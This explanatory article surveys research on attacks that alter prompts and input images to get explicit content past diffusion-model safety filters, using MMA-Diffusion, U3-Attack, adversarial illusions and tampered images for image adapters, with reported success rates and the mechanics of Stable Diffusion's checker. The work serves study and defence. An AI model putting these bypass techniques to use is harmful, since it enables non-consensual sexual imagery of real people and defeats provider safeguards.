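# Text-and-Image Attacks on Diffusion Models, and Their Transfer from Images to Video

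## How text and images steer a diffusion model, and where the filters sit

A diffusion model is a neural network that produces an image or a video by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. Most take a written prompt, and many now also take a picture, so a user can upload a photo and ask for an edit, a variation or a short clip. Developers add filters meant to stop sexual, violent or otherwise unwanted output, and since 2022 researchers have studied how those filters fail. Much of this research concerns the prompt alone, but text-and-image attacks use the prompt and the input image together. Related work studies image-to-video generators, which turn a still image and a prompt into a video clip. A picture altered with the help of an image model can sometimes disturb a video model too, which is called image-to-video transfer. People can also use the technique to protect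 their own photos, altering them so that a generator fails to edit or animate them. This is called image immunisation.

When the filters fail, the person harmed is often someone who never used the system. In the gravest case, a stranger uploads a real person's photo and turns it into sexual imagery. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind the open image model Stable Diffusion, warned that deepfakes affect women disproportionately. Image input makes the problem worse because a text-only generator can depict only people who appeared in its training data, while one that accepts photos can depict anyone from a single picture. Filter failures also harm viewers who see violent images they did not ask for and people deceived by faked scenes.

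### From a prompt to a picture

Suppose a user types "a man reading a newspaper on a park bench" into Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion is a sensible example because most published attacks and defences use it, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024).

The network's ability comes from practice at undoing damage. During training, developers take a clean image $x_0$ and mix it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$. In the notation of Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, the noisy image at step $t$ is

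$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, so that the last step holds practically nothing but noise. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and has to predict $\epsilon$; training minimises the squared error of that prediction. Generation runs the other way. The system draws pure noise, the network predicts the noise in it, a sampler removes some of it, and the cycle repeats until an image remains. Early models needed around a thousand such steps, and later samplers skip most of them.

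Denoising pixels directly takes a lot of computation. Rombach and colleagues therefore first trained an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder that turns the latent back into pixels. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid. Factors between 4 and 16 gave a good balance between speed and fidelity. All the denoising then happens on latents, and the decoder runs once at the end.

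So far nothing has tied the picture to the bench or the newspaper. That is the job of the text encoder, which in Stable Diffusion comes from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network encodes images and the other encodes text, and both produce vectors of the same length. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes training on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. For each batch of $N$ pairs, as the textbook account in *Generative Models* (2026) explains, the training procedure computes the similarity of every image to every caption, an $N \times N$ table, and adjusts both networks so that the true pairs score high and the mismatched ones low. The measure is cosine similarity,

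$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The result is a shared embedding space, in which a photo of a cat and the words "a photo of a cat" end up close together. Much of this literature rests on that one property. Attackers use it, and so do some of the filters.

The encoded prompt reaches the denoising network through cross-attention. At each layer the network computes queries $Q$ from the current noisy latent, and keys $K$ and values $V$ from the text features, and combines them as

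$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

with $d$ the length of the key vectors. Each position in the latent thus gets a weighted mix of the prompt's features, with the most weight on those whose keys match its query. The region that is turning into a newspaper draws mainly on "newspaper". Samplers usually strengthen the prompt's pull further. At every step they predict the noise twice, with the prompt and without it, and push the result past the first prediction in the direction away from the second (classifier-free guidance).

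Some recent video generators use a language model instead of CLIP as their text encoder. *Wan* (2025), an open family of video generators, compared several text encoders and found that umT5, a multilingual language model, did best. *Motif-Video 2B* (2026) uses another language model, T5Gemma2. A weakness in CLIP's text encoder may therefore not exist in a recent video generator, but a weakness in its image encoder could still matter because Wan uses that encoder.

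### How an input image enters

If the same user uploads a photo of the man on the bench, the photo's effect depends on where it enters the process.

In editing, the model can start from the photo instead of random noise. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) adds a chosen amount of noise to the input and then denoises it as usual. The noise hides fine detail but leaves the layout, so the output keeps the rough composition while the model fills in the rest. The output ranges from the input itself, when no noise is added, to an unrelated image at the maximum. On pictures of rooms and churches, Meng and colleagues found that more noise made the results more realistic but less faithful to the input.

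In inpainting, the user masks part of a picture, and the model fills it with new content that fits the surroundings. Rombach and colleagues stack the masked photo onto the noisy latent as extra input channels, so the network receives the untouched parts throughout the process. Inpainting worries people who think about abuse because whatever lies outside the mask, such as a face, stays recognisable.

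An image adapter uses the photo more as a second prompt. The best-known design is that of Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *IP-Adapter*. The photo goes through CLIP's image encoder, which reduces it to a single vector, and a small network unfolds the vector into four feature vectors of the kind that a prompt produces. Earlier adapters had simply joined such image features to the text features and sent both through the existing cross-attention. Ye and colleagues argued that this loses detail, because the layers that compute keys and values had learned to handle text. They gave the image its own keys and values and added the two results:

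$$Z^{\text{new}} = \text{Attention}(Q,K_{\text{text}},V_{\text{text}}) + \text{Attention}(Q,K_{\text{image}},V_{\text{image}}).$$

The original model stays frozen, and the adapter adds only about 22 million parameters. The adapter also works, without retraining, on other models fine-tuned from the same base, so a great many generators can use the same publicly available image encoder. The denoising network receives only CLIP's summary of the image, not the pixels, and two photos that look quite different to a person can have similar summaries.

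In an image-to-video generator, the photo usually serves as the first frame. The common method, used by Wan, Stable Video Diffusion and CogVideoX, is again to stack channels. Wan's pipeline puts the photo before a series of blank frames, compresses the whole series with a video autoencoder, and joins the result to the noisy video latent, along with a mask that marks which frame to preserve and which to generate. CLIP's image encoder also turns the photo into features that reach the network through a separate cross-attention, much as in IP-Adapter. The Wan team added this second input late in training, after finding that frame-level information alone gave the model too little context when it had only one or two frames to work from.

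*LTX-Video* (2025) instead encodes the photo into latent tokens and places them among the noisy tokens of the frames to be generated. It labels the photo's tokens as already clean, so the network builds the motion around them. *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (2025) classifies such methods by how much of the image they preserve. Semantic conditioning conveys the general content, while fine-grained conditioning conveys the layout and detail. Wan uses both. An attack on a video generator must therefore account for the autoencoder, the CLIP-type encoder, or both, depending on the model.

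### Where the filters sit

A prompt filter runs before the system generates anything. The simplest version is a list of forbidden words. Some filters also measure perplexity, which is how improbable the text is according to a language model, because prompts produced by a search algorithm tend to be gibberish. Others embed the prompt and compare it with embeddings of unwanted concepts. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) argues that comparing a prompt with one concept at a time is too crude. It proposes adding a small network on top of CLIP's text encoder that reshapes the embedding space for this purpose and compares the prompt with whole sets of harmless and harmful concepts. All of these filters check only text, so they cannot detect a problem in an uploaded photo.

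Concept removal changes the model's weights or steers its sampling so that the model no longer produces a given kind of content, even when a prompt for it gets past the filter. Zhang and colleagues found that the safety defences they surveyed, whether they screen prompts or change the model, work fairly well against prompts that name the unwanted content but much less well against prompts that evoke it without naming it.

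The safety checker runs last, on the picture that the decoder produces from the latent. In principle this is the strongest of the three positions, because it makes no difference whether the unwanted content came from the words or from the photo. *Mirage* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) describes three common designs. One measures the picture's similarity to unwanted concepts in CLIP's space, another is a classifier trained to label whole pictures as safe or unsafe, and the third, NudeNet, is a detector that searches the picture for exposed body parts. These can give different results for the same image, so an attack that gets past one may fail against another, and a result against "the safety checker" means little unless the design is specified.

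### Stable Diffusion's built-in checker

The checker that came with Stable Diffusion in 2022 is of the CLIP type, and it is worth knowing exactly, since researchers still test against checkers of its kind. Its makers published the code but no explanation. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the code what version 1.4 does:

- CLIP's image encoder turns the finished picture into a vector of 768 numbers.
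- The checker computes the cosine similarity between that vector and each of 17 stored vectors. Each stored vector is CLIP's embedding of a word or short phrase for something unwanted.
- Every stored vector has its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22. If any one similarity exceeds its threshold, the user gets a black image.

The checker also holds three "special care" vectors, which represent depictions of children. If the picture is close enough to any of these, all 17 thresholds drop by 0.01, making the check stricter.

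In a simplified example with invented numbers, the space has two dimensions instead of 768. The first number stands for nudity and the second for everything else in the picture. The stored vector for nudity is $(1, 0)$, with a threshold of 0.19. A picture with the embedding $(1, 5)$ has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{26} \approx 0.196$ to it, so the checker blocks the picture. If more unrelated detail changes the embedding to $(1, 6)$, the nudity is the same, but the similarity falls to $1/\sqrt{37} \approx 0.164$ and the picture goes through. An embedding of $(1, 5.2)$ gives about 0.189 and also goes through, unless a special care vector has matched, which lowers the threshold to 0.18 and makes the checker block the picture.

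The real checker shares this toy case's weakness, which Rando and colleagues call prompt dilution. CLIP condenses the whole picture into one vector, so harmless content pulls that vector away from the stored concept even though a person would still call the picture explicit. One request that exploited this got explicit output past the checker about half the time. Rando and colleagues suggest cutting the picture into parts and checking each separately, or retraining CLIP to give explicit content more weight.

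A larger gap was that all 17 entries on the checker's list concerned nudity or sex, so the checker let violence and gore through. Its makers had stored only the vectors and later explained that they withheld the words to spare users the explicit content. Rando and colleagues embedded long lists of candidate words, looked for matches, and recovered 15 of the 17 exactly.

The checker also blocked harmless images. It blocked 8 of 15 attempts to generate pictures of one well-known politician in swimwear, but none when the researchers put other people in the same scene. These were small trials on a single early version, so they don't measure failure rates for today's commercial services. They do show that a filter based on a threshold in CLIP's space inherits CLIP's associations, including odd ones.

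Rando and colleagues conclude that removing unwanted material from the training data would probably prevent more misuse than any filter on the output. For open models, a simpler reason to agree is that anyone who runs the weights on their own machine can remove the code that calls the safety checker. Attacks on safety checkers therefore matter mainly when someone other than the attacker runs the system.

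### Perturbations, access and the two rates

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, here an image, computed to make a model misbehave. Researchers limit the size of the change to make it hard to notice, though this does not guarantee that a person will overlook it. Shi and colleagues write the limit as $\|x - x_{\text{adv}}\|_p < \epsilon$, where $x$ is the original image, $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the altered one, and $\epsilon$ is the size limit (unrelated to the noise above). The limit usually applies to each pixel separately, so no colour value may change by more than $\epsilon$. If the values run from 0 to 255 and the limit is 5, a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 115 to 125.

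Within the limit, attackers look for the most effective change by gradient-based optimisation. They write down a loss $L$, a number that falls as the model's behaviour approaches what they want. It might be the distance between the image's embedding and some target embedding. The model is differentiable, so they can compute the gradient of $L$ with respect to every pixel, which gives the direction in which a small change to that pixel would lower the loss. Projected gradient descent, the standard method, repeats two operations:

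$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k - \eta\,\nabla_x L(x_k)\big).$$

The part in brackets takes a small step of size $\eta$ against the gradient. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any pixel value outside the limit back to the limit. In the example above, a value that reached 127 would be set back to 125. A person immunising a photo can run the same loop with a different loss that is lower when the edit fails.

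This method suits images better than prompts because a pixel's value can change by a tiny amount, while a word can only be replaced with another word. Searching a large vocabulary for replacements is slow and tends to produce unnatural text. Shi and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that denoising can remove small changes to an image, so they target the encoder in front of the diffusion model, which represents the image's meaning before denoising begins.

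All of this assumes that the attacker can compute gradients. An attacker with white-box access can do so directly, using the target's architecture and weights. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and see the output, which from a hosted service may be an image or a refusal with no explanation. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) add a grey-box category in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* for attackers who have only part of the system, such as its encoder.

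Without the target's gradients, an attacker can use a surrogate, a model they can inspect and hope resembles the target. They optimise the perturbation on the surrogate and then submit the altered image to the target. The attack has transferred if it works there too. What "black-box" means in a given paper depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target. Shi and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who knows nothing about the diffusion model or the checker but has a surrogate encoder with functions similar to the target's. That is realistic for generators built on public CLIP encoders, because anyone can download dozens of variants, but much less so for a commercial system with undisclosed components.

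Two rates recur in the results. The bypass rate is the share of attempts that get past the filters, whatever the output shows. The attack success rate is the share that get past the filters and also produce the intended content, as judged by a stated evaluator. Researchers disagree about who or what that evaluator should be.

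## Altering the prompt and the image together

Suppose an editing tool has a prompt filter that screens requests and a safety checker that examines the results. Someone uploads a photo of an acquaintance, masks her clothes for inpainting and asks for nudity. The filter rejects the request if it contains a forbidden word. Different wording may get past the filter, but the better it works at producing nudity, the more likely the checker is to block the picture. Altering only the photo might get the result past the checker, but the filter would still reject a plainly worded request before it reached the generator.

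An attacker who faces both filters therefore has a reason to alter both the prompt and the photo. Changing the prompt is meant to hide the request from the prompt filter. In this kind of text-and-image attack, the unwanted content still comes from the prompt, and changing the photo is meant only to lower the safety checker's score for the finished picture.

*MMA-Diffusion*, by Yang, Gao and colleagues (CVPR 2024), is the founding example of an attack that alters both the prompt and the image. They knew of little earlier research that used the image input to obtain prohibited content. As a threat, the attack is now mostly of historical interest, because the open models it targeted date from 2022 and 2023 and some newer generators have replaced CLIP's text encoder with a language model. But researchers still compare new attacks with it, and their re-runs have shown which parts of it still work.

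### Hiding the request

MMA-Diffusion first searches for a prompt that contains no forbidden word but has nearly the same embedding as a forbidden prompt. Yang and colleagues assumed that the prompt filter was a word list. Such a prompt is possible because a word list compares spellings, while the generator receives the vectors that the text encoder computes, and many different strings produce similar vectors. The researchers used the encoder's gradients to search for a suitable string, excluding the listed words. The string did not have to make sense, and the resulting prompts are mostly word fragments and stray punctuation. Earlier attacks had changed only a small part of the original prompt, which left them far fewer strings to choose from.

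To test the prompts alone, they took 1,000 captions from a web dataset that a classifier had scored as almost certainly adult. They made an altered prompt for each caption and generated four images from it. An attempt succeeded if the prompt passed a simple filter and an automated detector found unwanted content in at least one of the four images. Averaged over three detectors, the attack succeeded 83.37% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model used for the search.

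The same prompts also worked on two models not used in the search. With four images per prompt, their success rate was 73.70% on SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion with two text encoders, and 76.73% on Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), a form of concept removal that steers sampling away from a list of unwanted concepts. With one image per prompt, the rates fell to 44.84% on SDXL and 53.37% on SLD. A set of about 1,000 human-written prompts on sexual themes succeeded 61.27% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with four images, but only 7.29% of the time on SDXL. Yang and colleagues attribute the SDXL result to similarities between text encoders and also report successes on two commercial services.

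*MMA-Diffusion*'s explanation for SLD's poor results is less convincing. The paper argues that SLD steers away from a fixed set of words, which the altered prompts avoid. But if an altered prompt has almost the same embedding as the forbidden one, leaving out the word should make little difference to a defence that acts after the text encoder. A simpler explanation is that the paper ran SLD at medium strength. *Universally Unfiltered and Unseen* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) later tested MMA-Diffusion's prompts against SLD at maximum strength, with two images per prompt. The attack succeeded in at least one image for 40.1% of the prompts, compared with 92.4% on unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.5. The rate was 30.1% against ESD, which removes concepts by changing the model's weights. Concept removal therefore weakens these prompts considerably but doesn't stop them.

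We can learn little about prompt filters from these figures, because the search excluded listed words and the filter in the experiment was also a simple word list, so the prompts were almost certain to pass. *AdvI2I* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reports a more demanding test with four kinds of filter. In that set-up, MMA-Diffusion's prompts succeeded every time without a filter. The success rate fell to 10% with a filter that compares embeddings, 6% with one that measures perplexity and 4% with a language model as the judge. It fell to zero with a keyword list, presumably because this list included words that Yang and colleagues' list did not.

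Zeng and colleagues then removed the remaining suggestive words from the prompts. The keyword list no longer stopped any attacks, but the success rate without a filter dropped from 100% to 64%, and filtering with the language model still reduced it to 2%. The researchers wanted to show that attacks through the image deserve more attention, so weak text attacks suited their argument. The result is plausible, though, because a prompt made of word fragments is easy to tell from ordinary English. The test does not establish how many harmless requests such filters would reject by mistake.

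Matching embeddings also has limits when the request concerns a particular person. If the filter's list includes names, the altered prompt has to evoke the person without naming them, and the generator may depict someone associated with them instead. Yang and colleagues found that prompts aimed at Joe Biden often produced pictures of Barack Obama. An uploaded photo of the person removes this difficulty, because the prompt only has to describe the change.

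### Hiding the result

The second aim is to change an input photo too little for most people to notice, but so that the picture the model generates from it scores below every threshold of the safety checker. The checker examines only the generated picture, which the attacker can't alter directly, so the attacker has to work out how changing the photo's pixels affects that picture and, in turn, its CLIP embedding. This takes gradients through both the generator and the checker, so the attack needs white-box access to both.

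In the simplified checker from the previous section, a small shift in the embedding, from $(1, 5)$ to $(1, 5.2)$, was enough to get the picture through with exactly as much nudity in it as before. Prompt dilution produces this kind of shift by adding visible clutter to the scene, while MMA-Diffusion produces it by making small changes to the pixels of the input photo.

The attack's loss includes only the stored concepts whose thresholds the picture currently exceeds, so a concept drops out once its score no longer exceeds its threshold. This helps keep the change to the photo small. However, the picture may end up only just within one checker's limits, and there is no strong reason to expect another checker to have the same limits.

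Yang and colleagues prepared 60 altered images. To avoid using real people, they started from pictures of people generated by Midjourney, and they masked the region to be edited. They first confirmed that Stable Diffusion's checker blocked the edits when the input was unaltered. Six people then judged whether the edits that got past the checker showed the unwanted content. With a plainly worded prompt, the attack succeeded at least once in four samples for 88.52% of the images, and a single sample succeeded 78.69% of the time.

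If every attempt had the same 78.69% chance regardless of the image, four attempts would succeed for

$$1 - (1 - 0.7869)^4 \approx 99.8\%$$

of the images. The actual figure was about eleven points lower. Some images apparently resisted the attack however often the model tried, while others let it through almost every time.

### Putting the two halves together

MMA-Diffusion optimises the prompt and the image separately, each against its own filter, and combines them only when it submits them to the generator. The altered photo still works when the prompt is altered too, even though the edit depends on both. The success rate in four samples was 85.48% with an altered prompt and 88.52% with the plain one. The rates are probably close because the two prompts have nearly the same embedding, so the generator makes nearly the same edit. With about 60 images, the difference of three percentage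 points amounts to roughly two images, which is too few to show that combining the two alterations lowers the success rate.

These rates apply to the one checker whose thresholds and stored vectors the attack had used. Yang and colleagues also tried the same altered images, without further changes, on two other classifiers of unsafe images, MHSC and Q16. With a plain prompt the success rates were 30.91% against MHSC and 20.00% against Q16, and with an altered prompt they were 29.09% and 20.00%. (The paper's running text gives the first pair the other way round. When Yan and colleagues repeated the test, they got 23.0% for MHSC and 16.4% for Q16, which supports the order in the table.)

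Even these lower figures may overstate how well the alteration transfers. Every checker misses some unsafe pictures, and the results table has no row for unaltered photos, so it is unclear how many of these pictures MHSC and Q16 would have passed anyway. The nearest thing to a baseline is SneakyPrompt, an earlier attack that changes only the prompt, which Yan and colleagues also tested. It succeeded in 13.1% of cases against MHSC and 9.8% against Q16. Out of 61 images, MMA-Diffusion succeeded on six more than SneakyPrompt against MHSC and four more against Q16.

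Rando and colleagues had argued that a safety filter should be open and well documented, because a system's security should not depend on keeping its parts secret. Stable Diffusion's checker gives this view some support, since keeping its forbidden words secret did nothing to hinder MMA-Diffusion, which needs only the stored vectors and the thresholds. But the attack did far worse against checkers it had not used, so a service that runs its own checker instead of the public one probably gains some protection, at least against this attack. Relying on that for long would be unwise, because Shi and colleagues have since built an attack for checkers whose internals the attacker does not know.

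### Alterations that work more than once

In MMA-Diffusion, the altered prompt replaces one request and the perturbation fits one photo, so each new request or photo needs a new computation. Yan and colleagues measured about half an hour for each prompt, while Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBreak*, put the time to prepare one complete attack at more than five hours. Someone who wants to harm one particular person can wait that long, but a reusable alteration would be much more useful to someone who wants to process many photos. To make one, the attacker optimises it on many examples at once, hoping that it will also work on other inputs.

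Zeng and colleagues adapted MMA-Diffusion in this way. They trained the perturbation on 1,800 image-prompt pairs, tested it on another 200, and counted successes with NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts. With Stable Diffusion's safety checker switched on, the success rate for nudity was 64.5% on InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits photos according to written instructions, and 39.5% on the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Lu and colleagues found a similar rate of 39.95% on the inpainting model, which fell to 19.64% when they removed sensitive words from the prompts.

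These rates are much lower than the original 88.52%, mostly for reasons other than the safety checker. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, the adapted attack reached only 68.5% and 42.0% without the checker, and turning it on lowered those rates by four points on one model and two and a half on the other. The reusable perturbation still got pictures past the known checker. The attack failed more often because the generator didn't produce content that NudeNet classified as nudity than because the checker blocked it. The different judges, prompts and photos could all contribute to the gap, so it can't be attributed to reuse alone.

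Zeng and colleagues make their own attack reusable in a different way, by training a small network that can alter any photo, so a new photo needs no new optimisation. Against the inpainting model without defences, the attack succeeded for 82.5% of the test samples, and for 76.0% when the photos were new to the network. Unlike MMA-Diffusion, it uses harmless prompts and puts the unwanted meaning in the photo.

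Yan and colleagues' U3-Attack kept the two-part design and made both parts reusable. For the text, they prepare a set of substitutes for each forbidden word once and reuse it in any request that contains the word, instead of rebuilding the whole prompt each time. This reduced the time per prompt from about 31 minutes to under three. The success rate improved much less. On unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.5, at least one of two images succeeded for 95.0% of prompts, compared with 92.4% for MMA-Diffusion. Against ESD, the rate was 30.8% for U3-Attack and 30.1% for MMA-Diffusion, and against SLD at its maximum strength, U3-Attack's rate was four percentage points higher.

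They also tried these prompts, without any image, on three commercial services. With MHSC as the judge, the rates for at least one success in four were 70.6% on Leonardo.Ai, 53.9% on Runway and 37.6% on OpenAI's DALL·E 3. These rates cover only the more promising prompts, because they had first discarded any altered prompt whose embedding was not close enough to the original's, which left 245 of 300.

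The image side changed more. Instead of a faint change across the whole photo, U3-Attack uses a visible patch that covers a small area. Inpainting leaves everything outside the mask nearly as it was, so a patch placed there survives into the finished picture, where it alters the single vector with which CLIP summarises the scene. As in prompt dilution, something unrelated to the nudity lowers the score of the whole picture. A person would notice the patch at once, but the attacker uploads the photo and doesn't need to hide the patch from anyone. A service that inspected uploads might detect the patch more easily than a faint perturbation, though Yan and colleagues did not test this.

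They compared the attacks on 61 pairs of photos and masks from the MMA-Diffusion experiment, using the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table gives the share of cases with at least one success in four samples. They optimised the patches only against Stable Diffusion's own checker, so the other two rows measure transfer.

| Safety checker | SneakyPrompt | MMA-Diffusion | U3-Attack, one patch per photo | U3-Attack, one patch for all photos |
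|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's own | 59.0% | 83.6% | 88.5% | 98.4% |
| MHSC | 13.1% | 23.0% | 34.4% | 54.1% |
| Q16 | 9.8% | 16.4% | 18.0% | 36.1% |

The reusable patch did better against all three checkers than patches optimised for a single photo, even though it had to work across many photos. Yan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A patch optimised on one photo can exploit incidental details that may change when the generator processes the photo, while a patch that has to work on 300 training photos must rely on something more stable. This explanation fits the results, and it suggests that reusability and transfer to unseen checkers may go together, since both depend on not overfitting to a single case.

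The advantage against unseen checkers shrinks if all four samples have to succeed. By that standard, the reusable patch still succeeds in 95.1% of cases against Stable Diffusion's own checker, compared with 60.7% for MMA-Diffusion. Against MHSC, it succeeds in 14.8%, compared with 9.8%. Against Q16, it falls slightly behind, with three successes in 61 cases to MMA-Diffusion's four. The patch therefore often gets one of four pictures past an unfamiliar checker, but rarely all four. One is enough for an attacker who can keep trying, but the stricter figures would be more relevant if a service limited attempts or suspended accounts after repeated blocks.

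U3-Attack needs less access than MMA-Diffusion. It uses only the generator's inputs and outputs to estimate how editing distorts the patch. It is only partly a black-box attack, though, because it needs gradients through a safety checker, and therefore the checker's weights, stored vectors and thresholds. Because the gradient computation leaves out the generator, preparing the patch took about 14 hours, compared with 58 for a version that also optimised through the generator. That version reached 70.5%, compared with 95.1% for the faster one.

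When a commercial system's safety checker is not public, the attacker has to prepare the patch on Stable Diffusion's checker and hope that it transfers. Yan and colleagues tested U3-Attack this way on a Runway inpainting model that had both a prompt filter and a safety checker. At least one of four samples succeeded in 36.1%, 39.3% or 32.8% of the 61 cases, depending on which of three detectors judged the output. Yan and colleagues describe this as about four times MMA-Diffusion's success rate. The reported gains of 28, 30 and 21 percentage points put the ratio between roughly three and four and a half. U3-Attack succeeded in 20 to 24 cases and MMA-Diffusion in about five to seven. This difference is unlikely to be chance, but one or two more successes for MMA-Diffusion would change the ratio noticeably.

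## Hiding unwanted meaning in the input image

In MMA-Diffusion and U3-Attack, the attacker asks for the unwanted content in the prompt, and the altered image only helps the result get past the safety checker. With an image adapter, the attacker can also convey that content through the image, because the generator takes meaning from CLIP's summary of it. If an attacker alters a beach photo so that its summary resembles that of an explicit picture, the generator will produce something like the explicit picture. The prompt can be harmless, and the photo still looks like a beach to people.

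### Pictures with the wrong embedding

*Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) studies the general form of this trick. An adversarial illusion is an altered image or sound that seems unchanged to a person but whose embedding is close to that of something unrelated chosen by the attacker. Many of the experiments use ImageBind, an open encoder that places images, text, sounds and other inputs in a shared embedding space.

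The trick works partly because pictures and their captions are not very close together in such a space. In ImageBind, the cosine similarity between an ordinary picture and its own label averaged 0.29 (an angle of about 73 degrees), compared with 0.09 (about 85 degrees) for a randomly chosen label. This modest gap is enough for training, but an attacker can raise the similarity much further. The smallest perturbation in the experiment, which changed each colour value by at most one step out of 255, raised the similarity to the false label to 0.57, about twice the average for true labels. A larger perturbation, of a size common in this literature, raised it to 0.96 (about 17 degrees).

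Zhang and colleagues tested whether a generator would follow these embeddings by passing them to BindDiffusion, which generates images from ImageBind embeddings, and labeling the results with a separate classifier. With altered pictures as input, 64% of the generated images matched the false label and none matched the original picture. With unaltered pictures, only 42% matched the true label, so BindDiffusion was not a very good generator. The targets were ordinary object names, and the experiment involved no safety filter.

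When applied directly to the altered pictures, the same classifier still gave 77% of them their original label, compared with 85% before the alteration. The perturbation had changed one encoder's representation of the picture, but it had little effect on this classifier, which did not use that encoder.

Steering a generator takes a closer match to the target than fooling a classifier, because the generator has to build a whole picture from the embedding, not just score the false label above the alternatives. In one experiment, the researchers altered pictures by querying ImageBind repeatedly, without access to its gradients, and stopped once a picture's embedding led to the false label. This worked for 98% of the pictures, but none of the images generated from them showed the target. With more queries, the average similarity to the target rose from 0.26 to 0.37, and 38% of the generated images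 matched it.

Whether an illusion transfers depends heavily on how closely the encoders are related. ImageBind's image encoder started out as a CLIP vision transformer. Perturbations prepared on another CLIP encoder of that type always worked on ImageBind, while those prepared on a CLIP encoder with an older, convolutional design never did. Perturbations prepared on both types at once worked on both. On Titan, a commercial Amazon encoder whose design is not public, only about 3% of the perturbations worked directly. Thousands of further queries per picture raised this to 42%, compared with 30% for queries alone, a difference of about six of the 50 pictures tested.

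### When the user is the victim

*Mind the Trojan Horse* (Chen, Dong and Xie, 2025) applied the idea to image adapters. Zeng and colleagues had already hidden unwanted meaning in photos for models without an adapter, but their attack allowed pixel changes at least eight times as large. Their attack had to influence the denoising process, whereas an attack on an adapter only has to change the encoder's summary of the image.

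The attacker in this study puts tampered copies of popular pictures online and never uses the generator themselves. Someone who wants a portrait in the style of a famous painting downloads one of these copies, uploads it with a harmless prompt, and gets an image containing nudity. Since the painting looks normal, the user blames the service. A safety checker doesn't solve this, because the user still learns from a refusal that their innocent request produced something explicit.

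Chen and colleagues tested 20 paintings with 50 prompts each, which gave 1,000 outputs for each of five combinations of generator and adapter. They altered every painting to target the same explicit picture. The results depend on how strongly the input image influences the output, which users of an image adapter can set. At half strength on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the standard adapter, NudeNet found nudity in 76.0% of the outputs from altered paintings and 0.6% of those from the originals. Uploading the explicit picture itself gave 90.4%. The lowest rate for altered paintings among the five combinations was 22.4% at half strength, but at three-quarter strength all five rates were between 57% and 83%.

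Adapters that copy the input image more faithfully are more vulnerable to this attack. Chen and colleagues also tried an adapter that mostly copies style, and NudeNet found nudity in only 12.6% of its outputs from tampered paintings. But when the input was the explicit picture itself, the rate was still only 15.6%, so the adapter produced little nudity because it copied the picture poorly. The attack should work better as developers make adapters more faithful to the input.

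They compared their picture target with a text target, the approach Zhang and colleagues had used. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 at full strength, the built-in safety checker flagged 95.3% of outputs with the picture and 93.5% with the text, but NudeNet found nudity in 81.4% with the picture and only 55.7% with the text. The text target tended to produce abstract or badly formed bodies. A word for nudity gives little information about pose or anatomy, which a picture conveys well.

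The most worrying application is virtual try-on, where a shopper uploads a photo of a person and a picture of a garment. NudeNet detected nudity in 56.2% of the outputs made with tampered garment pictures, compared with 0.2% for the originals. Chen and colleagues are mainly concerned with damage to the service's reputation, but the person in the photo is also harmed, because the system shows them undressed without anyone asking it to.

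Concept removal did not stop the attack, probably because it was designed with text prompts in mind. The adapter adds its own cross-attention layers for the picture, while the tested version of ESD, a concept-removal method, had changed other parts of the network. On a model protected this way, tampered pictures could still produce nudity in nearly 80% of outputs, compared with 35.4% for a strong attack through the prompt alone.

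Checking the uploaded picture looks more promising. In the encoder's space, the tampered paintings had an average similarity of 0.30 to the word "nudity", compared with 0.17 for the originals, so a service could block uploads above some threshold. But the innocent user would still be refused, so Chen and colleagues prefer an encoder trained to ignore such perturbations, which would let the user have the picture they asked for.

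These attacks assume that the tampered picture reaches the generator intact. Zhang and colleagues found that JPEG compression cut their illusions' success rate on ImageBind's image classification from 100% to 5%, although perturbations designed to withstand compression still succeeded 88% of the time. Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, report that purification with a generative model brings the success rate on ImageBind close to zero. Chen and colleagues' perturbations did survive real uploads, working on a public try-on demo and on the web version of Kolors, a commercial image model. The threat they describe also depends on people finding the tampered copies, choosing them over clean ones and then blaming the service, which they did not test.

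### Getting past an unseen checker

An attacker who wants to obtain explicit pictures, and not just embarrass the provider, must get past the safety checker. Chen and colleagues made a small start on this. One of their tampered pictures, designed to produce a busy, stylised scene, evaded the Kolors checker about 60% of the time. This is another example of prompt dilution.

Mirage, the attack by Shi and colleagues, is a more systematic attempt. As with altered prompts, steering the generator more accurately towards explicit content also makes a block more likely. Mirage tries to avoid this by pulling the picture's embedding towards the target while pushing it away from concepts that filters commonly block. It has some room to do both because the embedding of an explicit picture also reflects the people, the setting and the style, and the attack can keep much of that while reducing the similarity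 to a general concept such as nudity.

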